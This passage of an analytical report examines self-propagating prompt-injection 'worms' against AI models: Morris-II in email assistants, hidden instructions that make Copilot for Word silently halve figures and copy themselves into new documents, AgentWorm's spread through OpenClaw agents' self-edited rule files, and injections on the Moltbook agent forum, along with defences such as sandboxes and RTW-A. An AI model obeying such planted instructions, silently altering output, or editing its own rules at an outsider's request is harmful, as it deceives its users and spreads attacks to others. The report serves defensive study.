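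The abstract of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the later, peer-reviewed version, reports that each compromised client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier success rate, this would take at least 100 emails, so the result presumably reflects either a higher rate or very busy mailboxes.

#### What "zero-click" leaves out

Cohen and colleagues call Morris-II a zero-click worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this means the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. In the attack Cohen and colleagues describe, the recipient must still make a request that brings up the email, as with EchoLeak, and must also send the resulting draft. An attacker might hide the copied instructions, but the private details would remain visible, so a recipient who reads drafts before sending them could break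 the chain. An assistant that sends replies automatically would remove this check.

The researchers also built a filter that compares each draft with the emails the model has just read. It caught every copy in the main test and raised a false alarm for about one harmless draft in 66. It performed worse on a different collection of emails, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

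### Copilot for Word

The data scientist Håkon Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, demonstrated the same kind of copying in Copilot for Word, a product people already use at work. Copilot can draft or edit a document using other files as sources. Måløy hid instructions in one of those files, where a reader would not see them. But Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so Copilot read the instructions and treated them as part of the user's request.

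The hidden instructions were in a market analysis that Copilot used as a source when writing a first-quarter financial report. Copilot halved every financial figure in the report, copied the instructions into it invisibly, and mentioned neither change. Måløy then gave Copilot the infected report as the only source for a second-quarter report. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), Copilot halved the figures again and added the instructions to the new draft.

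Copilot can use an infected file that the user didn't choose, because it can search OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. In Måløy's test, it found the market analysis there, outside the folder with the other sources, and used it. Microsoft says Copilot can base one draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, and few people are likely to read all 20 first.

#### Two fixes that failed

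Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and the company confirmed it on 31 March. On 3 April Microsoft released a new editing feature, which blocked his original wording. Måløy verified this on 9 April, but the same day he reproduced the attack with a reworded text that gave Copilot a different task.

On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, the whole chain worked again on the newer GPT-5.6 with modified instructions. Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reports that Måløy, who had already postponed publication at Microsoft's request, offered two more weeks. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report. The attack still worked, and he withheld its exact text.

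Telepolis wrote that another fix was in preparation, but there seems to be no public report that Microsoft has released it. The Hacker News found no separate Microsoft advisory and no entry in the public vulnerability databases. Microsoft says its classifiers help block injected instructions, though they may not be available in every Copilot feature. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether the classifiers detect this text.

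Microsoft can repair some Copilot flaws completely. Måløy had earlier found that a web page could plant an unwanted memory in Copilot, and Microsoft fixed this for every customer with no action needed from them, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The Word problem is harder to fix because Copilot must read source files to work. Måløy argues that a model used as a filter has the same weakness, since it must read the attacker's text to judge it and the text may influence its judgement.

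Comparing input with output, as Cohen and colleagues did for email, might catch the copying, but it would probably raise more false alarms than with email because reports often repeat passages from their sources. Word could also stop giving invisible text to the model. An attacker would then have to put the instructions where people might notice them, although Copilot might still follow them.

### The comparison with macro viruses

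The Hacker News says that the chain "does not propagate on its own", because each hop requires someone to draft or edit another document with Copilot. But people do this in their ordinary work, so the attacker does nothing after planting the first file. This is contagion as defined here, since the document is the host and Copilot makes the copies. In older terms it is closer to a virus than a worm, despite headlines such as Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026).

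Word documents carried an earlier kind of contagion in the 1990s. A document can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and some macros were viruses. The first to spread widely was Concept, in 1995. When someone opened an infected document, Concept copied itself into Word's standard template, and from there into documents they saved afterwards. People then passed it on by exchanging files as usual.

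With Concept, opening one infected file was enough to infect a person's later documents on any subject. Måløy's instructions do not alter Word itself, so they enter a new document only if Copilot reads an infected one while working on the new one. An infected document therefore probably leads to fewer new infections than it would have with Concept.

Macros were also easier to block. Word can distinguish a macro from the surrounding text, and Microsoft eventually made Word warn users before running macros, then block them by default in files from the internet. A malicious instruction to Copilot is text like the rest of the document, so Microsoft can't block it in a similar way and keep Copilot useful.

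### What would set the speed and reach

Most of the documents that Måløy's instructions could infect have not been written yet, so the instructions' spread depends on how many new documents people make from each infected one.

Suppose people use an infected report as a source for four Copilot drafts, Copilot copies the instructions into 80 per cent of them, and half of the infected drafts still contain the instructions when somebody next uses them. The reproduction number is then 1.6. With two drafts per report it is 0.8, and the outbreak dies out.

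The average number of descendants per document can mislead, because people reuse some documents far more than others. If one document in ten serves as a source 20 times and the others never do, the average is two. Yet even if every copy succeeds, more than nine in ten outbreaks that start from a randomly chosen document will die out. The rest could grow quickly, so a company has good reason to check its templates and standard reports first.

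When people always draft a monthly report from the previous month's, each report gives rise to only one new report, so the instructions can persist in the series but not multiply. If they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each copy, they have about a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year.

Speed also depends on how soon people reuse each document. Ten generations take ten days if they reuse it the next day, and two and a half years if they reuse it the next quarter. Macro viruses spread much faster once they could email themselves instead of relying on people to share files. Melissa, in 1999, emailed an infected document to the first 50 addresses in the victim's address book and spread around the world within days. Copilot did not send documents out automatically like this in Måløy's demonstration.

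Hidden instructions may survive editing. A person who rewrites the visible text of a report can easily miss an invisible passage, though copying two paragraphs into a new file will probably exclude it. The published accounts of the Word attack don't report how often the instructions survive either kind of edit, or how often they succeed in copying themselves. The 20-hop figures for Morris-II are a poor substitute because they come from emails and older models.

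Because the instructions copy themselves exactly, their wording cannot change when a filter starts to block them. Microsoft's first fix would therefore have disarmed every document containing the original text, including files that nobody knew were infected. Måløy's quick workaround shows that an attacker could start a new outbreak, but only by planting a new document.

### No documented outbreak

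Måløy's disclosure reports no use of the Word attack against real victims, according to The Hacker News. He demonstrated it in a commercial product, but on documents he had prepared himself. Morris-II has only spread in a laboratory. Cohen and colleagues kept it away from existing email services so that it could not escape. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the Morris-II work as proof of feasibility.

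Before the Word case, Brodt and colleagues classed only three of the 36 cases in their survey as AI worms. One of them, AgentHopper, was a demonstration with coding assistants in which instructions spread through code repositories.

A small outbreak among documents could go unnoticed, because the text is invisible and the file it came from may be gone. Someone who found halved figures in the second-quarter report would see only the company's own first-quarter report among its sources. Telepolis reports that Måløy wants generated documents to record their sources and the changes the model made. Investigators could use such a record to trace the infection back to the market analysis, though it would not prevent an infection.

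Until Microsoft has a reliable fix, Måløy advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted, inspect attachments before giving them to the assistant, and check Copilot's output before sharing it. Ordinary proofreading may catch a wrong figure but won't reveal white text on a white page.

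## AgentWorm: instructions that spread between personal agents

Some personal agents keep their working rules in text files that they can edit and that they reread at every start. These files are an equivalent of the Word template that the macro virus Concept infected. *AgentWorm*, which first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, describes a worm that uses them. Researchers from Peking University and four other universities tested the worm on OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose skill marketplace attackers had abused earlier that year.

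### How the loop works

Each OpenClaw agent has files that describe its personality, its working rules and what to do when a session begins. OpenClaw adds these files to the model's instructions at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. The agent may also read messages in group chats where other people's agents take part. As in other prompt injections, the model can mistake a message from one of those agents for a legitimate request.

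The worm spreads in a loop:

1. An infected agent posts a message in a shared chat that presents some extra steps as routine setup.
2. A second agent believes it and writes the steps into its own file of working rules.
3. OpenClaw loads the file at the next start, and the agent carries out the steps, which include a harmful action of the attacker's choice.
4. The file also tells the agent to pass the worm on whenever it is active in a shared chat, where a third agent may read it.

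In one recorded run, the second agent changed its file 25 seconds after the first agent's message and sent the same message to a newcomer within two minutes. In its written reasoning, the second agent treated the change as ordinary configuration work.

The host is an agent together with its files. The instructions spread by contagion because, after the first message, they need only the owners' ordinary use of their agents and no further action by the attacker.

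### Why lasting memory matters

Agents in *Agent Smith* lost the malicious picture once enough newer pictures had arrived, but new messages do not remove old text from a file of working rules. In a separate test, the researchers infected agents in 90 trials and restarted each agent five times. The instructions were still in the file after every restart, and the agents repeated the harmful action after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on how the worm had reached them.

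An agent that stays infected for longer has more chances to infect others. Suppose an infected agent meets one new agent per session and infects it 63 per cent of the time. If the infected agent loses the instructions when the session ends, the reproduction number is 0.63 and the outbreak dies out. If it keeps them for ten sessions, the number is 6.3. Agents that lose the instructions after one session could still sustain an outbreak, but each would have to meet at least two new agents per session.

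*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review that uses OpenClaw as its example, also describes the stored workspace as the place where an injection can outlast the conversation that delivered it. Injections can arrive by routes other than chat messages, because OpenClaw skills can write directly to the agent's lasting memory, according to MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems.

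### Results by model

The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine, connected only by a simulated chat service. They tested five models with three ways of delivering the worm:

- The infected agent shares the address of a web page that contains the instructions.
- It recommends a malicious skill on ClawHub, whose setup steps contain them.
- It writes out the instructions in a chat message.

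They combined each of these routes with three harmful actions: collecting information about the computer, wasting its processing power, and fetching further orders from a web page. They tested each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, the infected agent had up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each.

A trial counted as a success only if the target stored the instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and then passed the worm on when it received a harmless message. The worm succeeded in 63 per cent of trials. The table gives the percentages by model and route.

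| Model | Web page | Skill | Chat message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 | 48 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 | 46 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 | 22 |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super often resisted attacks that came through a chat message or a web page but rarely resisted those that came through a skill. Only Kimi-K2.5 resisted skill attacks in a large share of trials. Four of the models were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on a popular model-access service, but none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are weak evidence about agents that run on those companies' models.

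Retrying helped the worm much more against some models than others. Further attempts succeeded in about half of the cases where the worm had first failed against DeepSeek-V3.2, but in only about 15 per cent of those where it had first failed against GLM-5.

When the worm in *AgentWorm* reached GLM-5 through a chat message, it succeeded in 62 per cent of trials if the harmful action was to collect information, but in only 16 per cent if it was to fetch instructions from a web page. These figures don't support the paper's claim that success is independent of the harmful action.

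Kimi-K2.5 stored the instructions in 65 per cent of trials, passed them on in 55 per cent and carried out the harmful action in 48 per cent. It sometimes recognised a dangerous command after the restart and refused to run it, but still spread the worm. Some agents in *Agent Smith* also spread the infection without carrying out the harmful action.

### What happens over several hops

The researchers tested how far the worm could travel by starting 30 chains for each route and following each chain for up to five hops. They apparently used only Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so the rates are probably higher than they would be with the other models.

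| Route | Success per hop | Average chain, out of five hops | Where the next agent gets the full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.96 | 4.8 | One file on ClawHub |
| Web page | 0.86 | 4.1 | One file on the attacker's server |
| Chat message | 0.74 | 3.0 | The infected agent's own message |

The chat message was the least successful route over several hops, although it was the most successful against Minimax-M2.5 in the main trials. The model readily followed the message but did not copy it reliably. As each agent restated the text, an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer, and the directions for changing the file became vaguer. The text drifted even though the worm's instructions required each new victim to paste back its file so that the sending agent could compare it word by word with the original.

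A constant success rate of 0.74 would give an average chain of only 2.2 hops, so failures were probably more common late in the chain. A gradual loss of meaning would fit this pattern, but the other two routes show a similar gap even though their text does not degrade.

Models copied text more faithfully than this in the longer Morris-II chains, so the loss in the chat messages may come from how this worm has agents restate the text. A differently worded attack might lose less.

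When the attack spreads through the skill or the web page, the infected agent passes on only a pointer, and the next agent fetches an exact copy of the instructions from one central file. This is still contagion, because the infected agent finds the next victim and sends it to the file. But ClawHub can delete the skill, and a hosting company can take the page offline, and either step would stop new infections by that route. Agents that already have the instructions would stay infected and keep recommending a skill or page that no longer exists.

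Only the chat message passes entirely from host to host, so defenders have no central file to remove. The message loses meaning as agents copy it, but this is less certain to end an outbreak than the single chains suggest. In a chain, one failure ends the spread, but an agent in a group chat may expose several others, and the worm can keep spreading even if only some of them catch it. If the number of infected agents grew fivefold in each round of contacts, an outbreak would reach 40,000 agents in about seven rounds. The text would then have to survive at most seven hops, only slightly more copying than the researchers tested.

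### The projection for 40,000 agents

The researchers also projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number active in April 2026 according to the project's own data. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others in every "interaction cycle" and that people clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle. On these assumptions, 95 to 97 per cent of agents end up infected, depending on the model. With Minimax-M2.5, this takes seven or eight cycles.

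The paper says elsewhere that Minimax-M2.5 agents would reach near-total infection in about five cycles. But even if no agents were cleaned, an infection that started with one agent would have spread to only about 3,800 by then.

#### Two different numbers

*AgentWorm* gives an "estimated reproduction number" of 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5, which is five assumed contacts times a success rate of 0.84. For Kimi-K2.5, it is 5 × 0.40, or 2.0. These figures count new infections in one cycle, but a true reproduction number covers the whole time an agent stays infected, which averages 20 cycles when 5 per cent of infected agents are cleaned each cycle.

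The paper also calculates a ratio that takes recovery into account. Let k be the number of contacts per cycle, p the chance of infecting each one, and γ the share of infections that people clean per cycle. While infected agents are rare, new infections multiply their number by 1 + kp in a cycle, and cleaning multiplies it by 1 − γ. The outbreak grows as long as

(1 + kp)(1 − γ) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the same condition as a ratio:

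ln(1 + kp) / −ln(1 − γ) > 1

With 5 per cent cleaning, this ratio is 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for Minimax-M2.5. The ratio and the 4.2 measure different things, so a ratio of 32 doesn't mean that the worm spreads eight times as fast.

#### How much cleaning would stop it

The condition also implies that cleaning would end the outbreak if γ were above kp/(1 + kp), which is about 67 per cent of infections per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 81 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. The paper concludes that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, but the highest rate in its projections is 50 per cent, and its own formula implies that cleaning above these thresholds would work.

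Whether anyone could clean that thoroughly depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't specify. If agents meet five others every minute, owners can't find and clean 81 per cent of infections in that time, but they might if those five meetings take a month. The threshold also assumes that people find new infections as readily as old ones.

The success rates in the formula could be too high or too low. They include up to three attempts at every contact. With only one attempt, the figure for Kimi-K2.5 falls from 2.0 to 1.1 new infections per cycle, and cleaning just over half of the infections would be enough to contain the worm. But the formula leaves out silent carriers, which spread the worm without carrying out the harmful action. Including them would raise the figure for Kimi-K2.5 to about 2.75.

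#### Five contacts

Nobody measured how many other agents an OpenClaw agent meets. Many personal assistants may deal almost entirely with their owners. According to *Security*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, an agent on most chat services answers a stranger's private message with a pairing code instead of processing it. It takes part only in groups its owner has approved, and usually responds only when somebody mentions it. But an agent on a public forum such as Moltbook may meet thousands of others. According to the same page, agents with access to the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. An agent that catches the worm in a public group could therefore carry it into a private one.

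The projection also assumes that agents keep meeting new partners. If an agent always deals with the same five, it may infect four of them in the first cycle and then have only one left to infect. The number of infected agents could grow fivefold at first and much more slowly after that.

Fewer contacts would make the outbreak easier to stop, so slow spread is a danger mainly when nobody is looking for the worm. In the paper's projection with one contact per cycle, the outbreak dies out if people clean half of the infections. But if they clean only 5 per cent, even one new contact every seven cycles would sustain an outbreak among agents that run on Kimi-K2.5.

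The size of the population matters less. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of AI agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late March 2026, over 12 times the figure in the projection. At the projected growth rates, infecting that many would take only two or three more cycles. But agents that are reachable from the internet do not necessarily chat with other agents.

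Some attackers don't need a worm. *ASTELD* cites a figure of more than 15,000 installations with known flaws that let an outsider run code on them directly. An ordinary script could attack all of these in parallel without having to manipulate a model.

The researchers acknowledge that a real outbreak would be slower than their tests suggest. Busy chats would distract agents from the worm's message, people might notice a strange request to change a file, and some services would shorten or filter the text.

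### Isolation breaks the loop

Many owners give their agents security rules in plain language. The researchers took such rules from public guides and tested them with four of the models. Without the rules, the worm succeeded in 65 per cent of trials. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55 per cent, and telling the agent to treat outside messages as data instead of instructions reduced it to 53 per cent. Forbidding the agent to change its own files at an outsider's request was most effective, but the worm still succeeded in 37 per cent of trials. When this rule failed, the agent had usually read both the rule and the worm's steps in its own file, given them equal weight, and followed the more specific text.

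OpenClaw also has technical controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. The next table shows the percentage of trials in which agents completed each step, averaged over the same four models.

| Control | Stored the instructions | Carried out the harmful action | Passed the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 71 | 76 |
| Restricted commands | 75 | 0 | 70 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the commands an agent may run prevents the harmful action but hardly affects the spread, because the agent edits its files with a separate tool. Infected agents can still pass on the worm without showing any sign of it, and the harmful action could start as soon as an owner relaxed the restriction. The worm's overall success rate under this control is zero, which could easily mislead an owner who doesn't check the results for each step.

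A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which an agent's tools run. In the test, any change to the agent's files stayed inside the sandbox and disappeared when the session ended, so the next session started with clean rules. This worked for every model and route because it did not depend on the model rejecting the message.

The protection depends on how the owner sets up the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* documents an option that lets tools inside the sandbox write to the agent's real workspace, where the worm's changes would presumably survive. It also describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". One drawback is that the sandbox has no network connection by default, so commands that need the internet fail unless the owner allows one. A less restrictive setting isolates group chats, where this worm spreads, but leaves the owner's main session outside the sandbox.

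#### How many owners use it

OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default, as *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) also reports. The paper warns that an injected instruction could in theory make an agent disable security features by changing its own configuration or code. Owners should therefore turn the sandbox on before an infection.

To see how many do, the researchers examined 82 readable configuration files that people had published on GitHub, including 36 backups of real set-ups and 14 files from active deployments. None had the sandbox on. Most of the backups (29 of 36) required authentication to connect to the agent, but this doesn't protect against a message that arrives in a chat the agent already reads.

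The share of owners who use the sandbox is probably small, but it may not be zero. *AgentWorm* says the researchers looked for the setting `tools.sandbox`. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration* page, that setting only lists the tools the sandbox allows or blocks, and a different setting turns the sandbox on. The page describes a later version of OpenClaw, but the count may still have missed owners who used the other setting. Even if the count is right, a sample of 36 backups can't rule out a true share of almost 10 per cent, and people who publish their configuration may not be typical.

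Inconvenience may explain some of the reluctance. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on a related control, which requires approval before the agent runs a command, and then switched to a weaker setting.

OpenClaw advises owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then what it may do, and to assume that somebody can manipulate the model. It usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless they also demonstrate a way around its access controls or sandbox. In the projection, strict access reduces k, while resistance to manipulation reduces p. But an access list doesn't block an approved contact whose agent has become infected, so a worm could still spread between the agents of friends or colleagues.

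### The same weakness in other frameworks

A patch could fix the problem if the flaw lay only in OpenClaw's code, as could a better model if it lay only in the model. To test this, the researchers adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, an assistant that Nous Research developed separately. The worm succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91 per cent for the skill route on OpenClaw.

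Two features of Hermes account for the difference. Its scanner checks new skills for suspicious patterns and blocked the original worm every time, although altered versions got through. Hermes also loads a skill's full text only when it is relevant to the conversation, so the worm had fewer chances to act.

Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes therefore reduced the skill route's success from 91 to 57 per cent. Keeping OpenClaw and replacing Minimax-M2.5 with Kimi-K2.5 reduced it from 91 to 53 per cent. The framework and the model both matter, and neither change removed the weakness. Both frameworks load stored text as trusted instructions and let the model change what they store. (They also have some things in common besides this design, since Hermes can install skills from ClawHub and has a tool for importing OpenClaw set-ups.)

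#### Chains across frameworks

The worm did not spread from an OpenClaw agent to a Hermes agent in these tests. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports infections that crossed between frameworks. Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C. Their program traced how each framework's code moves stored text into the model's input and found 31 places where an attacker's instructions could persist and return.

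Zha and Wang concentrated on task lists that agents consult on a schedule. An agent that has stored the worm's instructions in its list reads them again at the next check and may send them to a shared chat without its owner asking. In each framework, and in one chain that crossed between frameworks, the worm infected three agents after a single message from the attacker. Zha and Wang call these three-hop chains, counting each infected agent as a hop. If the attacker's message infected the first agent directly, the worm passed between agents only twice.

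Agents with few permissions also infected agents with more, which then used those permissions to carry out the attacker's orders. Restricting one agent may therefore do little to protect its owner if a more powerful agent trusts its messages.

Zha and Wang withhold the frameworks' names and versions, the exact storage locations and the attack texts because the developers are still working on fixes. This is sensible, but they also leave out many measurements. They say that instructions worked more often when the framework presented the stored text as part of a user's request than as background rules, but describe the rates only as "high" and "lower". They also report, without figures, that automatically optimised text survived summarising better than ordinary text. If so, the loss of meaning in *AgentWorm*'s chat messages may be a weaker barrier than it seems.

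Zha and Wang report a compliance rate of 100 per cent for two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials. Both are small models that newer ones have since replaced. They also suggest that the worm could compromise every agent within reach in minutes if agents check their task lists often enough. Chains of three infected agents are very limited evidence for that, and the published results are not enough to estimate a reproduction number.

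### A defence that tracks what the agent has read

Zha and Wang tested whether the owner of an agent in framework A could stop the worm by taking away some of the agent's permissions. Without permission to send messages, the agent stayed infected but could not spread the worm. Without permission to write files, it did not stay infected but could still pass the worm on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also left the agent unable to do its normal work.

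The second result suggests a gap in the evidence for sandboxes. *AgentWorm* tested for spread by sending an agent a harmless message in a new chat and checking whether it passed the worm on. This test might have missed an agent that forwarded the worm immediately and then forgot it. A sandbox that discards file changes prevents lasting infection, but busy agents might still pass the worm on within one session.

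Zha and Wang argue that neither writing nor sending is dangerous in itself. The danger comes from a sequence: an agent stores an outsider's text, reads it again later, and then does something with consequences. Their proposed defence, RTW-A, has the framework label text from untrusted sources and interrupt this sequence:

- The agent cannot change its core rules while it is running. Only an administrator can update them.
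- The framework does not load a file with untrusted text into the model while the agent has risky permissions, such as sending messages or running commands.
- Lasting memory accepts only short, structured entries that pass a fixed check. The model can propose an entry but cannot approve it.
- After the agent reads a message, email or web page from outside, it loses its risky permissions until somebody approves an action, a separate check clears the text, or the session starts afresh.

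They also prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. Reloading stored untrusted text violates the second rule, and the fourth prevents harmful action after outside text first arrives. The proof is short because it assumes that the framework catches every relevant read and every risky action, keeps its labels accurate across sessions, and never clears dangerous text by mistake. A real system could fail at any of these.

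Zha and Wang tested the defence only on framework A, where it blocked all of their attacks, and they report that normal work continued. They have not published how much it slows an agent down or how often it needs the owner's approval. The fourth rule could be a serious nuisance, because an assistant that has just read an email from outside could not answer it without approval. People who approve every draft after a quick glance would also approve the worm's messages.

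## Moltbook and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The worm in *AgentWorm* succeeded in 63 per cent of laboratory trials, and the researchers always knew which agent had sent each message. Outside a laboratory, an observer often sees only that many agents did the same thing. Two events in 2026 involved large numbers of agents reading one another's messages. In January, Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, opened. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In both cases, behaviour may have spread from agent to agent, but each agent may also have arrived at some of it separately.

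### Common sources and chains of infection

Epidemiologists have long distinguished between two kinds of outbreak. In a *common-source* outbreak, all the patients catch the disease from one place, such as a contaminated well. In a *propagated* outbreak, they catch it from one another.

One clue is how the number of new cases changes over time. If 60 wedding guests eat the same spoiled dish, nearly all fall ill within a day or two, and then the cases stop. Measles arrives in waves about 12 days apart, because each patient takes roughly that long to fall ill and infect others. A source that stays contaminated produces a steady run of cases until somebody shuts it off.

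This clue is weaker for agents because a hop can take only a couple of minutes, as in *AgentWorm*. Waves that close together would look like a single burst.

People who were not exposed can also provide a clue. When cholera struck London in 1854, the physician John Snow traced it to a water pump in Broad Street. Workers at a brewery on the same street mostly escaped the disease, and Snow learned that they drank beer and had their own well. They breathed the same air as their neighbours, so their good health suggested that the water was the cause.

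Investigators can also compare virus samples, because viruses accumulate small copying errors that often reveal who infected whom. An instruction that agents copy exactly has no such errors to compare. The gradual loss of meaning that weakened *AgentWorm*'s chat messages would help an investigator trace their spread.

An outbreak can also be of both kinds. Waste from a sick baby probably contaminated the Broad Street well, which then infected people who drank from it. A forum can work the same way, because many agents read it and any of them can write to it.

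### Why similar agents can look infected

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) explains why it is hard to detect influence by observing a network. Suppose two friends jump off a bridge, one after the other. The second may have copied the first, but they may also have become friends because they both enjoy danger, or the bridge may have been collapsing under them.

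Cheating can look contagious even when no agent influences another. Suppose half of a group of agents are stuck on tasks they can't solve, and 60 per cent of the stuck agents eventually cheat, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Suppose also that stuck agents contact only other stuck agents, and the rest contact only each other. An agent whose contact cheats then has a 56 per cent chance of cheating too, while an agent whose contact doesn't cheat has only a 21 per cent chance. An observer who didn't know which agents were stuck could mistake this difference for contagion.

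If the observer did know, the difference would disappear within each group. Shalizi and Thomas show that, without strong assumptions, an observer has to measure every trait that affects both who is connected and how they behave. Seeing who acted first doesn't help much, because an agent that started work earlier will tend to reach the same idea earlier.

The problem is worse with copies of one model. Two copies may respond to the same article in the same words, which two people seldom do, and the same frustrating task may lead both copies to the same forbidden shortcut. Copies are easier to investigate in one respect, because their weights are identical. If one copy acts and another doesn't, the difference must come from their inputs or settings, which an operator can record, or from chance.

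### Moltbook had the channel

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post while people watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Most seem to have run on OpenClaw, the personal assistant that *AgentWorm* attacked.

An OpenClaw agent wakes at regular intervals, and Moltbook instructed it to visit every four hours or more. On each visit the agent read what others had posted and decided whether to post or comment. A post could therefore carry instructions for an agent to store, act on and repost, as the chat messages in *AgentWorm* did.

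If each infected agent infected one more every four hours, a single infection would spread to 40,000 agents, the population in *AgentWorm*'s projection, in about 61 hours. Researchers collected between nine and 17 days of Moltbook posts, so an outbreak at that speed would have had time to appear in them.

Moltbook also nearly fit *AgentWorm*'s assumption that agents keep meeting new partners. Li found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between two agents began with a comment on a new post that had few votes. Agents seldom returned to the same partner, and only about 1 per cent of the connections made by commenting on another agent's post went both ways.

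#### Exposure, obedience and spread

Researchers have counted malicious posts in several ways. Li cites a finding by the Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6 per cent of Moltbook's content contained injected instructions. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, had a language model sort 228,684 posts, and a security specialist reviewed those it labelled malicious. The result was 1.48 per cent, but this includes scams and other attacks as well as prompt injection. (10a Labs also classed 18.28 per cent of posts as harmful, mostly for insults or manipulative rhetoric.)

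In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched posts and comments for known attack patterns. Their figures imply about 590 prompt injections, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the content. Including what they call API injection would add about 2 per cent, so the estimates depend heavily on what counts as an injection.

These figures measure exposure, meaning what an agent might read on the forum. An agent is infected only if it follows the instructions it reads, and an outbreak also requires agents to pass those instructions on.

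Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring obedience. They classed 4.9 per cent of the responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive, while 17 per cent treated the attack as a topic for philosophical discussion. But an agent can write that it agrees and then do nothing, or obey without replying. One post tested obedience more directly, with hidden instructions for agents to reply with a code word and their names. An agent that replied as instructed had obeyed, but it had not passed the instructions on.

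A rough calculation suggests that self-sustaining spread was possible. Attack posts drew eight comments on average, of which 4.9 per cent complied, or about 0.4 compliant replies per post. If each compliant reply came from a different agent, and each of those agents copied the attack into three new posts, the reproduction number would be about 1.2. This estimate is too high if many agents complied without copying the attack, and too low if many obeyed without replying.

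But none of these studies appears to describe an injection that spread from agent to agent by itself on Moltbook. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because none of them seems to have tried to trace one. The share of attacks also shows no sign of a growing outbreak. Zhang and colleagues found that it peaked at 20 per cent on the second day and soon settled at around 4 per cent. A small outbreak could still be hidden among the remaining attacks.

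The share of attacks is a better guide here than their number because growth alone could explain a rising count, as with the malicious skills on ClawHub. Zhang and colleagues counted 149 agents on 30 January and over 27,000 by 5 February, so the population doubled about every 19 hours.

#### Repetition without infection

Some of the most repetitive content on Moltbook was a message that created units of a cryptocurrency token. Zhang and colleagues found identical copies posted 2,411 times under 136 names, and they attribute all of the posts to a single operation that ran many accounts. Somebody who looked only at the text and the names might have mistaken the posts for contagion and counted 135 new infections.

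10a Labs found two spam campaigns on Moltbook, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. This speed is evidence against spread from agent to agent, because agents that visit every four hours could hardly have infected one another that quickly.

The phrase "my human" also spread widely because every agent could read it in the same file. Before a shutdown at the end of January, 17.2 per cent of posts used it or similar language to refer to the agent's owner. Li traced the wording to Moltbook's own instructions to agents, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with that day. The phrase therefore came from a common source, like the well, although a reader of the forum might easily have thought that agents picked it up from one another.

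A high score also doesn't show that many agents read a post, let alone believed it. The four highest-scoring posts each had more than 585,000 points, and all of them urged agents to free themselves from human control or used similar rhetoric. Three came from accounts that Li identifies as part of a coordinated group, which produced about a third of the comments in his early data. Another post from the period described a flaw in the voting system.

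#### How many accounts were acting alone

If a person told an agent what to post, the post is poor evidence that the agent picked up the idea from another agent. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. An exposed database also let outsiders post as any agent.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish independent activity from human direction. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts at regular intervals scores close to zero. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as influenced by humans. The remaining 29.9 per cent were unclear.

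The first figure may be too low. An agent that woke every four hours and posted at random on half of its visits, without human involvement, would score about 0.7 and fall into the unclear group. It would have to post on more than three visits in four to count as autonomous. On the other hand, the accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the number of visits a four-hour cycle allows. Some of them may have been simple scripts on a timer.

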